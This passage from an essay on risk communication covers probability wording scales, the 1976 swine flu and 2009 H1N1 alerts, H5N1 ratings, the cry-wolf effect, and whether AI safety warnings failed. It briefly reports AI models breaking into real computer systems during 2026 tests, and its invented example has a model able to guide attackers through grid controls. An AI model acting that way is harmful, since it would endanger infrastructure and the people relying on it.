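Demichelis and Ongaro also want communication specialists to write for the public, because officials need probabilities and cost-benefit analyses while residents need help with their own decisions. This is sensible if the evaluator checks the final text. At L'Aquila, the scientists' conclusions had been changed to "no danger" by the time they reached the television audience.

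### Scales that stop too soon

Many organisations use a fixed list of words for probabilities. ODNI publishes one for American intelligence analysts, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British equivalent. The IPCC's list appears in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

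| Scale | Lowest term | What it covers | Next standard term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | "Almost no chance" or "remote" | 1–5% | "Very unlikely", 5–20% |
| UK intelligence | "Remote chance" | Above 0% to about 5% | "Highly unlikely", about 10–20% |
| IPCC | "Exceptionally unlikely" | 0–1% | "Very unlikely", 0–10% |

A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% wouldn't change the wording on any of these scales, and neither would many tenfold increases. A British analyst would call both 0.4% and 4% a "remote chance", and an IPCC author would call both 0.05% and 0.5% "exceptionally unlikely". The American scale has no term for anything below 1%. Even the highest forecast for L'Aquila, a daily probability about two thousand times the long-term average, would have fallen in the lowest British and IPCC categories.

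The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But readers don't reliably understand the words as intended. In a CIA questionnaire on 41 expressions, policy offices consistently read lower probabilities into them than intelligence analysts did. Verma, Howgego and Padma describe a study in which people in many countries misunderstood the IPCC's terms, and whose researchers urged the panel to print the percentage every time. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range when there is enough information, and warn that readers may interpret a term differently when the consequences are severe.

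### A scale in factors of ten

One remedy is to add levels at the bottom of the scale, each covering a factor of ten, such as 0.001% to 0.01% a year, 0.01% to 0.1%, and 0.1% to 1%. Every tenfold increase would then move a risk up one level. British analysts could already do this, because the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* allow other probability terms if the analyst explains what they mean.

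A threefold increase might not move a risk up a level. The running example starts at the bottom of the 0.1% to 1% level and stays within it, while a trivial rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would cross a boundary. Levels that each spanned a factor of three would show smaller increases, but few evaluators can estimate a risk that accurately. The steps also differ greatly in absolute size. A rise from 1% to 10% adds a thousand times as many percentage points as one from 0.001% to 0.01%, though each is a rise of one level.

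Even levels this wide can give false precision. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.02% to 1.4%, which overlaps three of them. An evaluator that uncertain should name all three and say which is most likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow for cases in which experts know only the order of magnitude, and ask them to explain their assumptions and how confident they are.

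The objection that numbers suggest false precision is weaker when an estimate includes a range that reflects the evaluator's uncertainty. Readers can see how little the evaluator knows from "about 0.3%, and possibly anywhere from 0.05% to 2%", but not from "very low". Levels such as "very low" are therefore most useful for sorting a long list of risks, with the estimate and its range printed beside each one.

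### A bad and a good version

Here is a bad version of the evaluator's warning:

> New tests show that AI has tripled the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Although such an attack remains very unlikely, everyone should take the threat seriously.

A better version, with invented details, would be:

> We estimate a 0.3% chance (3 in 1,000) that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a large country for more than a week in 2027, if present safeguards stay in place. Our estimate for 2026 was 0.1% (1 in 1,000), so the risk has about tripled. The 2027 figure could be as low as 0.05% or as high as 2%, and the increase is probably between twofold and fivefold. The blackout would cost about $1 trillion, so the increase adds about $2 billion a year to the expected loss. We raised the estimate because a new model showed in a test that it could guide attackers through a power grid's control systems.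 We have not found a significant error in last year's estimate. Grid operators without spare equipment and a rehearsed recovery plan should arrange both now. Households need only their usual emergency supplies. There is a 99.7% chance that no such blackout will happen in 2027, so a year without one would not show that this estimate was wrong. We will review it on 1 July 2027. The warning lapses when outside testers confirm that safeguards prevent attackers from using the model this way.

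"Catastrophic cyberattack" could mean many things, so the better version defines an event that people could recognise afterwards and gives a year. It states the old and new probabilities, both out of 1,000, before saying that the risk has tripled. It drops "very unlikely" because the phrase describes both the old risk and the new one. It replaces "new tests show" with "we estimate" because the test measured what a model can do, and the evaluator had to judge what attackers would do with it.

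The range for the increase is narrower than the range for the new level because some errors would affect both years' estimates equally. The warning includes the expected loss because some officials might otherwise dismiss 3 in 1,000. The sentence about last year's estimate makes clear that the evaluator thinks the danger has really grown.

"Take the threat seriously" doesn't tell anyone what to do, and some readers would probably do something useless or harmful. The better version tells grid operators what to arrange and households that they needn't do more than usual. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, because people react differently to each. Stating the 99.7% here also records in advance that the evaluator expects a quiet year. The review date commits the evaluator to looking again, but the warning has no fixed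 expiry date, unlike Japan's earthquake advisories.

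## Pandemics: raising an alert and standing it down

Japan can lift an earthquake advisory after a week, but a new influenza virus may circulate for months before anyone knows whether it will cause a pandemic. Health officials have to decide how much to do in the meantime and when to stop.

### Fort Dix, 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick men had that winter's ordinary strain, but on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in four of them, including the dead man. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study commissioned by the next administration's health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) explain that experts were alarmed because the virus had apparently passed from person to person and hardly anyone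 under 50 would have immunity to it. It was also related to the virus thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

By March, investigators had found thirteen cases and evidence that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They had found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

CDC's advisers met on 10 March. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They kept these figures to themselves because they were personal judgements and not scientific facts. Within days, officials were describing the risk quite differently:

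| March 1976 | Who | How they described the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Most advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| 13th | David Sencer, CDC's director, in a memo | "a strong possibility" |
| 15th | A senior health official, to health secretary David Mathews | "Unknown" |
| 15th | Mathews, to the budget director | "there will be a major flu epidemic" |
| 24th | President Ford, to the public | "a very real possibility" |

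Mathews had asked what the probability was. He later recalled reasoning that "unknown" must at least mean more than zero, and "that's enough for action if you know in time". That rule would justify a national programme against almost any threat. In his note to the budget director, he presented a possible epidemic as a certain one and included a projection that the virus would kill a million Americans.

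Mathews had also merged the question of whether the virus would spread with the question of whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had the same low figure in mind for each. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and, once spreading, a 2% chance of being that deadly, the chance of both was 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

### "Go or no go"

Sencer's memo presented the choice as "go or no go". Going ahead meant buying enough vaccine for all 213 million Americans and trying to vaccinate them within three months. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an answer within two weeks. But that deadline applied only to making the vaccine, so the government could have waited until after March to decide whether to inject it.

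According to a reporter who attended the meeting, Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him, and officials left him out of the group of experts who met Ford on 24 March. Ford asked that group for objections, and there was a long silence. One expert later regretted not telling him to hold off vaccinating until they were sure the threat was real.

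Vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million civilians received the vaccine in two and a half months, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the pandemic never came. The programme's monitoring system then detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Later estimates put the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 400 cases.

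Officials suspended the programme on 16 December to investigate the side effect, not because anyone had announced that a pandemic was no longer likely. Mass vaccination never resumed. In March 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, did not include swine flu in his influenza outlook for the coming year.

### A bad decision or bad luck

The advisers had thought all along that there would probably be no pandemic, so the lack of one is little evidence of whether the decision was good. Many people in Washington still remembered the programme as a fiasco. Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

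The gamble looks reasonable by the cost-loss rule. The table in *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* lists 34,000 American deaths in the fairly mild pandemic of 1968. A 2% chance of another like it amounts to 680 expected deaths. The programme's budget was $135 million, or about $200,000 for each of those deaths if the vaccine prevented them all. That is roughly $1 million in today's money, which is the value the L'Aquila researchers put on a life. If the chance were 20%, the cost per death prevented would be a tenth as much, and the case would be stronger again for a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918.

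This arithmetic is a much stronger argument for making the vaccine than for injecting it. Vaccinating the whole country would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Nobody knew about that risk in March, but Alexander's general view was that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people, especially when injecting 200 million people.

Waiting would also have given officials more evidence. Suppose they had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and had thought that a pandemic virus would have an 80% chance of causing an outbreak somewhere else by October. If none appeared, the chance would fall to

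(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%.

Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to give immunity, while influenza could make someone ill within days and cross the country by plane. The programme's actual pace supports their objection, since vaccinating everyone at 16 million people a month would have taken more than a year. Alexander thought people would get vaccinated much faster once they heard of outbreaks in other cities. He may have been right, but relying on that would have been risky.

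Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the officials for deciding more than they had to and for failing to prepare to reconsider. I think the criticism is right. Ordering the vaccine was a good decision, although it turned out not to be needed, but promising in March to give it to everyone was a mistake even given what officials knew then. They could have ordered the vaccine, prepared the clinics and set a date in September to decide who should have it.

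Califano had to make a narrower decision in early 1977, after an outbreak of the ordinary Victoria flu in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. He released the combined vaccine for people at high risk, despite the danger of Guillain-Barré syndrome, because influenza would be much more dangerous to them if it spread.

### The "false pandemic" of 2009

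A new H1N1 influenza virus began spreading in the spring of 2009. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase alert scale based on where a virus was spreading. Phase 5 meant sustained spread in at least two countries in one of WHO's regions, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant sustained spread in another region as well. WHO declared phase 6 in June. The scale did not account for severity, so the phase would have been the same for a virus as deadly as the 1918 influenza and for one that made most people ill for only a few days.

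Officials could not have waited to find out which it was. Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues pointed out in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (2009) that governments must act while the threat still looks modest, and so weigh the small but nearly certain harm of a precaution against a much less certain danger. But once it became clear that most cases were mild, WHO could not lower the phase to reflect this, because the virus was still spreading.

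Critics called it a false pandemic. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who argued that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that it no longer required a completely new virus or severe disease. They wrote that a virus that fitted the new definition "but not the old one" appeared almost immediately. Others alleged that vaccine manufacturers had influenced WHO.

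WHO asked an independent committee to investigate, under the chairmanship of Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme. According to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011), the preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance. The final report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), kept that conclusion but criticised WHO for having no consistent, understandable measure of severity and an unnecessarily complicated set of phases. The committee also found that WHO had invited suspicion by changing its online descriptions of a pandemic without explanation. Its broadest conclusion was that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, which would be surprising if the main problem in 2009 had been overreaction.

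WHO ended the alert in August 2010 by announcing a "post-pandemic period", in which it expected the virus to behave much like seasonal flu. This ending was better than the one in 1976 because WHO announced it and gave a reason. The death toll continued to mislead people, though. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* compares 18,500 deaths worldwide in 2009–10 with a million in 1968–69. The lower figure includes only laboratory-confirmed deaths, and the true number was probably more than ten times higher.

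### How agencies describe H5N1 in 2026

H5N1 bird flu has spread to mammals around the world, including American dairy cattle, but it does not spread easily between people. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), published on 23 November, counted 75 human infections with H5 viruses in the United States since 2024, three of them fatal. Four were new cases in Washington and Oregon. One of the four patients died, the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). CDC concluded that the new cases "do not change" its low rating of the risk to the public.

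The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) issued its own update on 1 December, after Oregon reported another case. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) reproduces it. The latest ratings are:

| Agency | General public | People exposed to infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | Low | Moderate to high |
| WHO | Low | Low to moderate |
| ECDC, for Europe | Low | Low to moderate |

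CDC and WHO may seem to disagree about farm workers because their ratings measure different things. WHO rates workers' risk of infection, while CDC combines the likelihood of infection with its impact. For example, CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) combined a very low likelihood with a moderate impact to rate the general public's risk as "low".

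*Overseas Emerging Respiratory Virus Intelligence* (2026), from New Zealand's health agency PHF Science, makes its risk rating easier to follow by including the impact and likelihood behind it. It rated the overall risk to the country "low", explaining that the disease could have a high impact but was very unlikely to start spreading steadily between people.

### Why "low" can coexist with growing concern

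A risk can still be rated "low" after large changes in an outbreak. In a joint assessment in May 2026, the UN's food and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health reported that detections in Europe's wild birds in autumn 2025 were ten times higher than a year earlier (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026). They also counted 1,088 infected dairy herds in 19 American states since 2024. They still rated the global risk to the public "low and unchanged" because the virus would need further genetic changes to spread efficiently between people, but warned that this "may change rapidly".

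An average American could catch bird flu from an animal or in a pandemic. The 76 infections recorded between April 2024 and late November 2026 average about 29 a year, which puts the yearly chance of catching it from an animal at about 1 in 12 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an H5N1 pandemic is 0.3% a year and that a pandemic would infect 30% of the population. The same person's yearly chance of being infected in a pandemic is then about 1 in 1,100, roughly ten thousand times higher. If the chance of a pandemic had been 0.1% the year before, that risk would have tripled even with no increase in human cases.

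That is why experts can become more worried while the rating stays the same. In November 2026, *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms* (Gray, 2026) reported warnings about bird flu and seasonal flu circulating at the same time. If both viruses infect the same person or animal, they can exchange genes and produce a new virus that spreads between people.

CDC has a separate method for judging this danger. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (IRAT) covers viruses that circulate in animals but not in people, and divides the problem into two questions. "Emergence" is the risk that the virus will become able to spread steadily between people. "Public health impact" is how much harm it could do if that happened. As CDC's *IRAT Virus Report H5N1 clade 2.3.4.4b* (2022) explains, experts score ten features of the virus from 1 to 10. CDC averages the experts'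 scores for each feature, multiplies each average by a fixed weight and adds the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Here s is the average score for a feature and w is its weight. CDC calculates one total for emergence and another for impact.

In 2022 CDC scored an H5N1 virus from an American wild duck 4.4 for emergence and 5.1 for impact (Avian Flu Diary, *CDC IRAT Updated Statement on HPAI H5N1*, 2023). Both scores are "moderate" (4.0 to 7.9). In 2024 CDC assessed an H5N1 virus from a Texas dairy worker and again rated its pandemic risk moderate, while rating the present risk to the public low (ESWI, *CDC pandemic review of US H5N1 virus on par with earlier assessments*).

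Keeping the two questions apart would have helped in 1976, but the scores are not probabilities. CDC (2024) warned that the tool "does not predict future pandemics", and multiplying 4.4 by 5.1 does not give an expected loss. Adding up the scores for a virus's features can also mislead, because high scores for some features don't make up for the lack of an ability the virus needs to spread between people. An emergence score could rise from 4.4 to 7.9 and still count as "moderate".

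### Committing in stages

ECDC's current guidance, *Scenarios for pre-pandemic zoonotic influenza preparedness and response in the EU/EEA* (Baka, Bergstrand and colleagues, 2025), comes close to answering Alexander's question. It describes 14 situations, from isolated cases after contact with infected animals to clusters of cases with no known source. Each has a score of up to 15, based on signs of spread between people, adaptation to mammals and severity. Some precautions should always be in place, and governments add others as the situation worsens.

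Baka and colleagues advise countries to assume the higher score when information is missing and correct it later, which is sensible if someone does correct it. The total score combines severity with signs of spread, so an isolated severe case could score as high as a cluster of mild ones. Baka and colleagues use the score to choose precautions, not to estimate the chance of a pandemic, but governments should still publish its parts as well as the total.

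The same approach can limit who receives a vaccine. By May 2026, five European countries had begun offering H5 vaccines, according to ECDC's *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026). They mostly prioritised groups such as vets, culling teams, laboratory staff and poultry workers. These people gain the most from a vaccine at today's level of risk, and vaccinating them doesn't commit a government to vaccinating everyone else.

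### Naming the findings that would end the alert

Baka and colleagues want national plans to include triggers for lowering the response as well as raising it. One reason to lower it would be a large fall in the amount of virus circulating in birds and other animals. A plan would need to define that fall carefully, because detections are normally low in summer. *Avian influenza overview June-August 2026* (2026) reports only 110 detections in European birds, but a more informative sign is that the virus affected fewer breeding seabirds and a smaller area than in earlier summers. A government could therefore require two consecutive years of low detections, compared season by season, before relaxing its precautions.

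The evaluator in the running example has already named a finding that would end the warning about power grids, which is confirmation from outside testers that safeguards work. If they confirm it in June 2027, the evaluator could announce:

> We are ending our warning about AI-assisted attacks on power grids. We now estimate a 0.1% chance (1 in 1,000) of a blackout lasting more than a week in a large country over the next twelve months, down from 0.3% for 2027. Outside testers have confirmed that new safeguards stop attackers from using the model to get through a grid's control systems, which was our condition for ending the warning. Such a blackout would still cost about $1 trillion. We gave almost no weight to the lack of a blackout so far this year, because we expected none even at 0.3%. Grid operators should keep their spare equipment and recovery plans, which are worth their cost at 0.1%.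 We will issue a new warning if attackers get around the safeguards or a similar model appears without them.

The evaluator can end the warning this way without calling the original estimate a mistake. If the testers had instead found that the model never had the ability, the risk would not have fallen in June, and the evaluator would need to publish a correction explaining why the first test was wrong.

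## Warning repeatedly without losing the audience

If outside testers can't confirm that the safeguards work, the evaluator will have to repeat the power-grid warning for 2028, and perhaps every year after that. Each new warning will probably follow a year without a blackout, and some readers will trust the evaluator less each time. They should lose a little trust, and they can calculate how much.

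### What a quiet year should cost the warner

Suppose a listener is unsure whether the yearly risk is p, as the warner claims, or some lower figure q. If the risk is the same every year, n years without the event change the odds in the warner's favour like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × ((1 − p) / (1 − q))ⁿ

If the evaluator puts the annual risk at 0.3% and the critics put it at 0.1%, ten quiet years reduce the odds favoring the evaluator's estimate over the critics' by only about 2%. Someone who said the event was 90% likely this year should lose far more trust, because a single quiet year cuts the odds favoring their estimate about tenfold. The evaluator's odds would take about 1,150 quiet years to fall by the same factor.

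The table shows how confident a listener should remain in various warners, starting from 50% and with 0.1% as the alternative:

| Claimed yearly risk | After one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 49.95% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 37.7% |
| 30% | 41.2% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9.1% | Practically zero |

When both probabilities are small, the percentage fall in the odds is roughly the absolute increase multiplied by the number of years. Here that is 0.2 percentage points times ten, or about 2%. The relative increase makes no difference. If the evaluator had claimed a threefold rise from 10% to 30%, ten years without a catastrophe would have cut the odds by 92%.

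A long period without a catastrophe can therefore discredit people who gave high probabilities, but it is almost no evidence against someone who gave a low one. It also can't show that the evaluator knew anything, since a wild guess of 0.3% would have fit the decade equally well. An evaluator who warned about twenty unrelated catastrophes would face a harder test. If the dispute in each case was between 0.3% and 0.1% a year, ten years without any of them would cut the odds favoring the higher estimate by a third.

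### Whether to warn less often

Real audiences may not tolerate the 99 false alarms before one wolf that Grace's arithmetic allows for. Aesop's villagers gave up after two or three. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a fall in trust or compliance after false alarms. Forecasters who fear it could wait until they are more confident before warning anyone.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculated how likely a wolf should be before the boy raises the alarm. They valued an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his alarms may then be false.

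They then assumed that people respond more often when the forecaster sets a higher threshold for warning. In the simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the threshold t, and the forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold is the one that maximises

t × (1 − t²).

The first term is the share of people who respond, and the second is the share of disasters that a warning precedes. A forecaster who warns at a threshold of 10% warns of 99% of disasters, but only a tenth of people respond, so the product is about 0.10. The product is highest, at 0.38, when the threshold t is 1/√3, or about 58%. The forecaster then misses a third of disasters, but more than half the public responds. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

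An evaluator of rare catastrophes can't use a threshold of 58%, because that would mean never warning. Roulston and Smith also found that when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. They pointed out that forecasters who publish probabilities don't have to guess how many false alarms their audience will tolerate, and should report their best estimate.

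### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared the two remedies of issuing fewer false alarms and publishing probabilities. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. The researchers recruited 388 students to play managers of a road maintenance company, and analysed the results of 354. On each of 60 nights, a manager could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above 20%.

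Most managers received advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program recommended salt:

| Program advised salt at | False alarms, as a share of its warnings | Freezes it missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
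| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that people's decisions matched the advice no more often than expected by chance, as measured by the decisions of managers who received no advice. There was a small cry-wolf effect. Trust was only about 0.4 points higher in the program with the fewest false alarms than in the one with the most. Compliance fell again at the 40% threshold, perhaps because the program missed so many freezes. Roulston and Smith's model doesn't lower compliance after missed disasters, so it may make high thresholds look better than they are.

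Among managers who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability of a freeze to the advice worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991. A perfect manager would have averaged $920, so the probabilities eliminated nearly half of the avoidable cost. The gain in trust, from 2.42 to 2.83, was only marginally significant.

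This supports publishing probabilities, but the probabilities in the experiment ranged from 8% to 51%. LeClerc also found that, in earlier versions of the task, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast when the chance of a freeze was between about 17% and 23%, which made salting only just worthwhile. A figure of 0.3% on its own might discourage precautions even more.

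Giving only the relative increase doesn't seem to solve this problem. In another experiment, LeClerc told some managers how much greater the odds of a freeze were than on a typical winter night. On ordinary nights, these managers made worse decisions than those who saw probabilities, and trusted the forecasts less.

### False alarms about tornadoes

Roughly three quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, so they offer a good test outside the laboratory. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes caused substantially more casualties where false alarms had been more common. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters later adopted "a higher threshold for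 warning". They miss more tornadoes as a result, but Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked residents of the southeastern United States about their own behaviour and reached a different conclusion. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio did not correlate with the true one, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

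The two studies measured different things, and people may act differently in a storm than they tell researchers they do. But if residents don't know how often their local warnings are wrong, it is hard to see how distrust could explain the extra casualties. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways that a comparison of casualties can't fully account for. There is fairly good evidence that a cry-wolf effect exists, but not that it is large enough to justify withholding warnings.

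A forecaster can also limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining why it happened. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand the reason for a false alarm will usually respond to the next warning as before. Repeated false alarms are harder to excuse, and when a hazard produces many of them, warnings about it become less effective at prompting people to act. The evaluator can explain a false alarm more easily than most forecasters can, because last year's warning already described a blackout as unlikely.

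### Whether AI safety advocates cried wolf

AI companies and safety advocates have issued warnings for years, and no catastrophe has followed. Critics of these warnings often cite GPT-2 first, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not fully release. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and called the partial release an experiment in responsible disclosure. People mainly feared fake news and spam. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted a flurry of news coverage about AI becoming "too dangerous to release".

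OpenAI released larger versions in stages. *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises the follow-up report, in which the company found no malicious use of the versions then available and counted five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI then released the full model too, calling the process "a test case" for developers of future powerful models.

OpenAI had not predicted a disaster, so no prediction failed. But the digital rights group EFF criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI also hadn't said how likely serious misuse was, or how much misuse would have justified its caution. Without a probability, nobody could work out how much trust the company should lose when nothing bad happened.

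The same problem affects a better-known warning, the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause in the development of more powerful systems. Companies kept developing them, and no catastrophe followed. In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because new systems kept appearing and none had ended the world.

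Defenders reply that asking for a precaution is not the same as predicting a disaster. This is mostly right, though asking for one does imply that the risk is above the cost-loss ratio. That ratio may be tiny if the possible loss is human extinction, so a few quiet years hardly count against the advocate. They count for more when the feared loss is smaller, because the advocate must then think the risk is higher.

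It is too early to call other forecasts wrong. In 2023, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. Critics have a stronger case against some proposed rules. The Future Society, a policy organisation, suggested strict controls in 2023 for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released models above that level without serious harm.

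More recent warnings sometimes include a date but still no probability. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Survival until then should reduce the odds in favour of that belief, relative to a belief that the risk is negligible, by about 10% if "could" means a 10% chance and by about 90% if it means a 90% chance. Readers who don't know which was meant will choose for themselves, and critics will probably choose 90%.

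### A growing hazard or the same claim again

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives another reason not to count AI warnings as failures. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

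The doctor's repeated warnings were reasonable because each concerned a larger dose. Scott Alexander contrasts them with those of an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that a Republican victory will lead to dictatorship. This danger doesn't necessarily grow with each election, so listeners should keep their original estimate unless Penny gives them new evidence. They should lose trust in her slowly if she puts the chance at 2% each time, and quickly if she puts it at 98%. He thinks AI is like the drug because it will eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous.

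The best objection to the comparison with drugs is that it assumes the risk must eventually grow, which the sceptics dispute. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but more capable AI need not mean a greater risk of catastrophe if safeguards improve as quickly as the models do. Part of Scott Alexander's prediction has already come true, since AI models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. Those break-ins show that the ability to do harm has grown, but they don't show that safeguards will fail to keep up.

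Sceptics can also point out that each safe step is evidence that the danger lies further away or doesn't exist. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose the patient could take, and a 90% chance that it becomes fatal at one of ten doses, each equally likely. The first dose has a 9% chance of killing the patient. After nine safe doses, the chance that the drug is dangerous at all has fallen from 90% to 47%. But if the drug is dangerous, the tenth dose must be the fatal one, so the chance that the next dose will be fatal has risen from 9% to 47%.

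So the doctor should be less sure that the drug is dangerous, as the patient says, but is right to worry more about the next dose. If there were a hundred possible doses instead of ten, nine safe ones would hardly change either probability. AI forecasters don't know how many steps there are, so both sides can take the same series of harmless models as support for their view.

Warners can make this dispute easier to settle by giving a probability of catastrophe for each new model. If they gave 20% for each of ten models and were right, all ten would prove safe only about 11% of the time. Listeners who then saw ten safe models could fairly conclude that the estimates were too high. If the warners had given 0.3% for each, listeners would learn almost nothing from the same result. A warner who says only that the next model might be the dangerous one can never be shown wrong, and so can't expect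 to convince sceptics.

### Warnings that may help to sell a product

Some critics think AI companies' warnings are partly advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that if a technology seems powerful enough to destroy civilisation, it will also seem capable of routine work such as answering email. Coxon had insisted that the danger was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, says that a commercial from Anthropic implied that AI could be deadly.

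Anthropic's August risk report attracted the same criticism because the company was preparing to sell shares. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) argued that Anthropic was using the risks to demonstrate its models' performance and signal to investors that it was still at the frontier. The report did reveal that the unreleased Model 2 had scored 62.8% on an internal test of research problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But it also revealed that Anthropic had accidentally left a biological safety filter off for outside contractors for almost a year, which makes the company look careless and seems unlikely to have been included to impress investors.

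The marketing theory is also hard to test, because critics can read a higher rating as an advertisement for a powerful model and an unchanged one as reassurance for investors. If they would have seen a sales pitch in either rating, the one Anthropic chose isn't evidence for their theory.

Anthropic's share-sale documents are weak evidence of what the company believes. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over the ones they leave out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little about risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus to cover them.

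A warning is more persuasive when acting on it would cost the company money. In *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Keeping those models private would mean giving up sales, which is good evidence that the employees are sincere, though they could still be overestimating the risk.

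A warning should carry less weight when its source has an interest in giving it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has made a catastrophe more likely. An independent evaluator would issue a warning 90% of the time if the risk had risen and 10% of the time if it had not. A warning from this evaluator should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 69%. A developer that benefits from seeming powerful might also warn 90% of the time if the risk had risen, but 60% of the time if it had not. Its warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. The listener should discount the developer's warning heavily, but has no reason to treat it as a sign that the model is safe.

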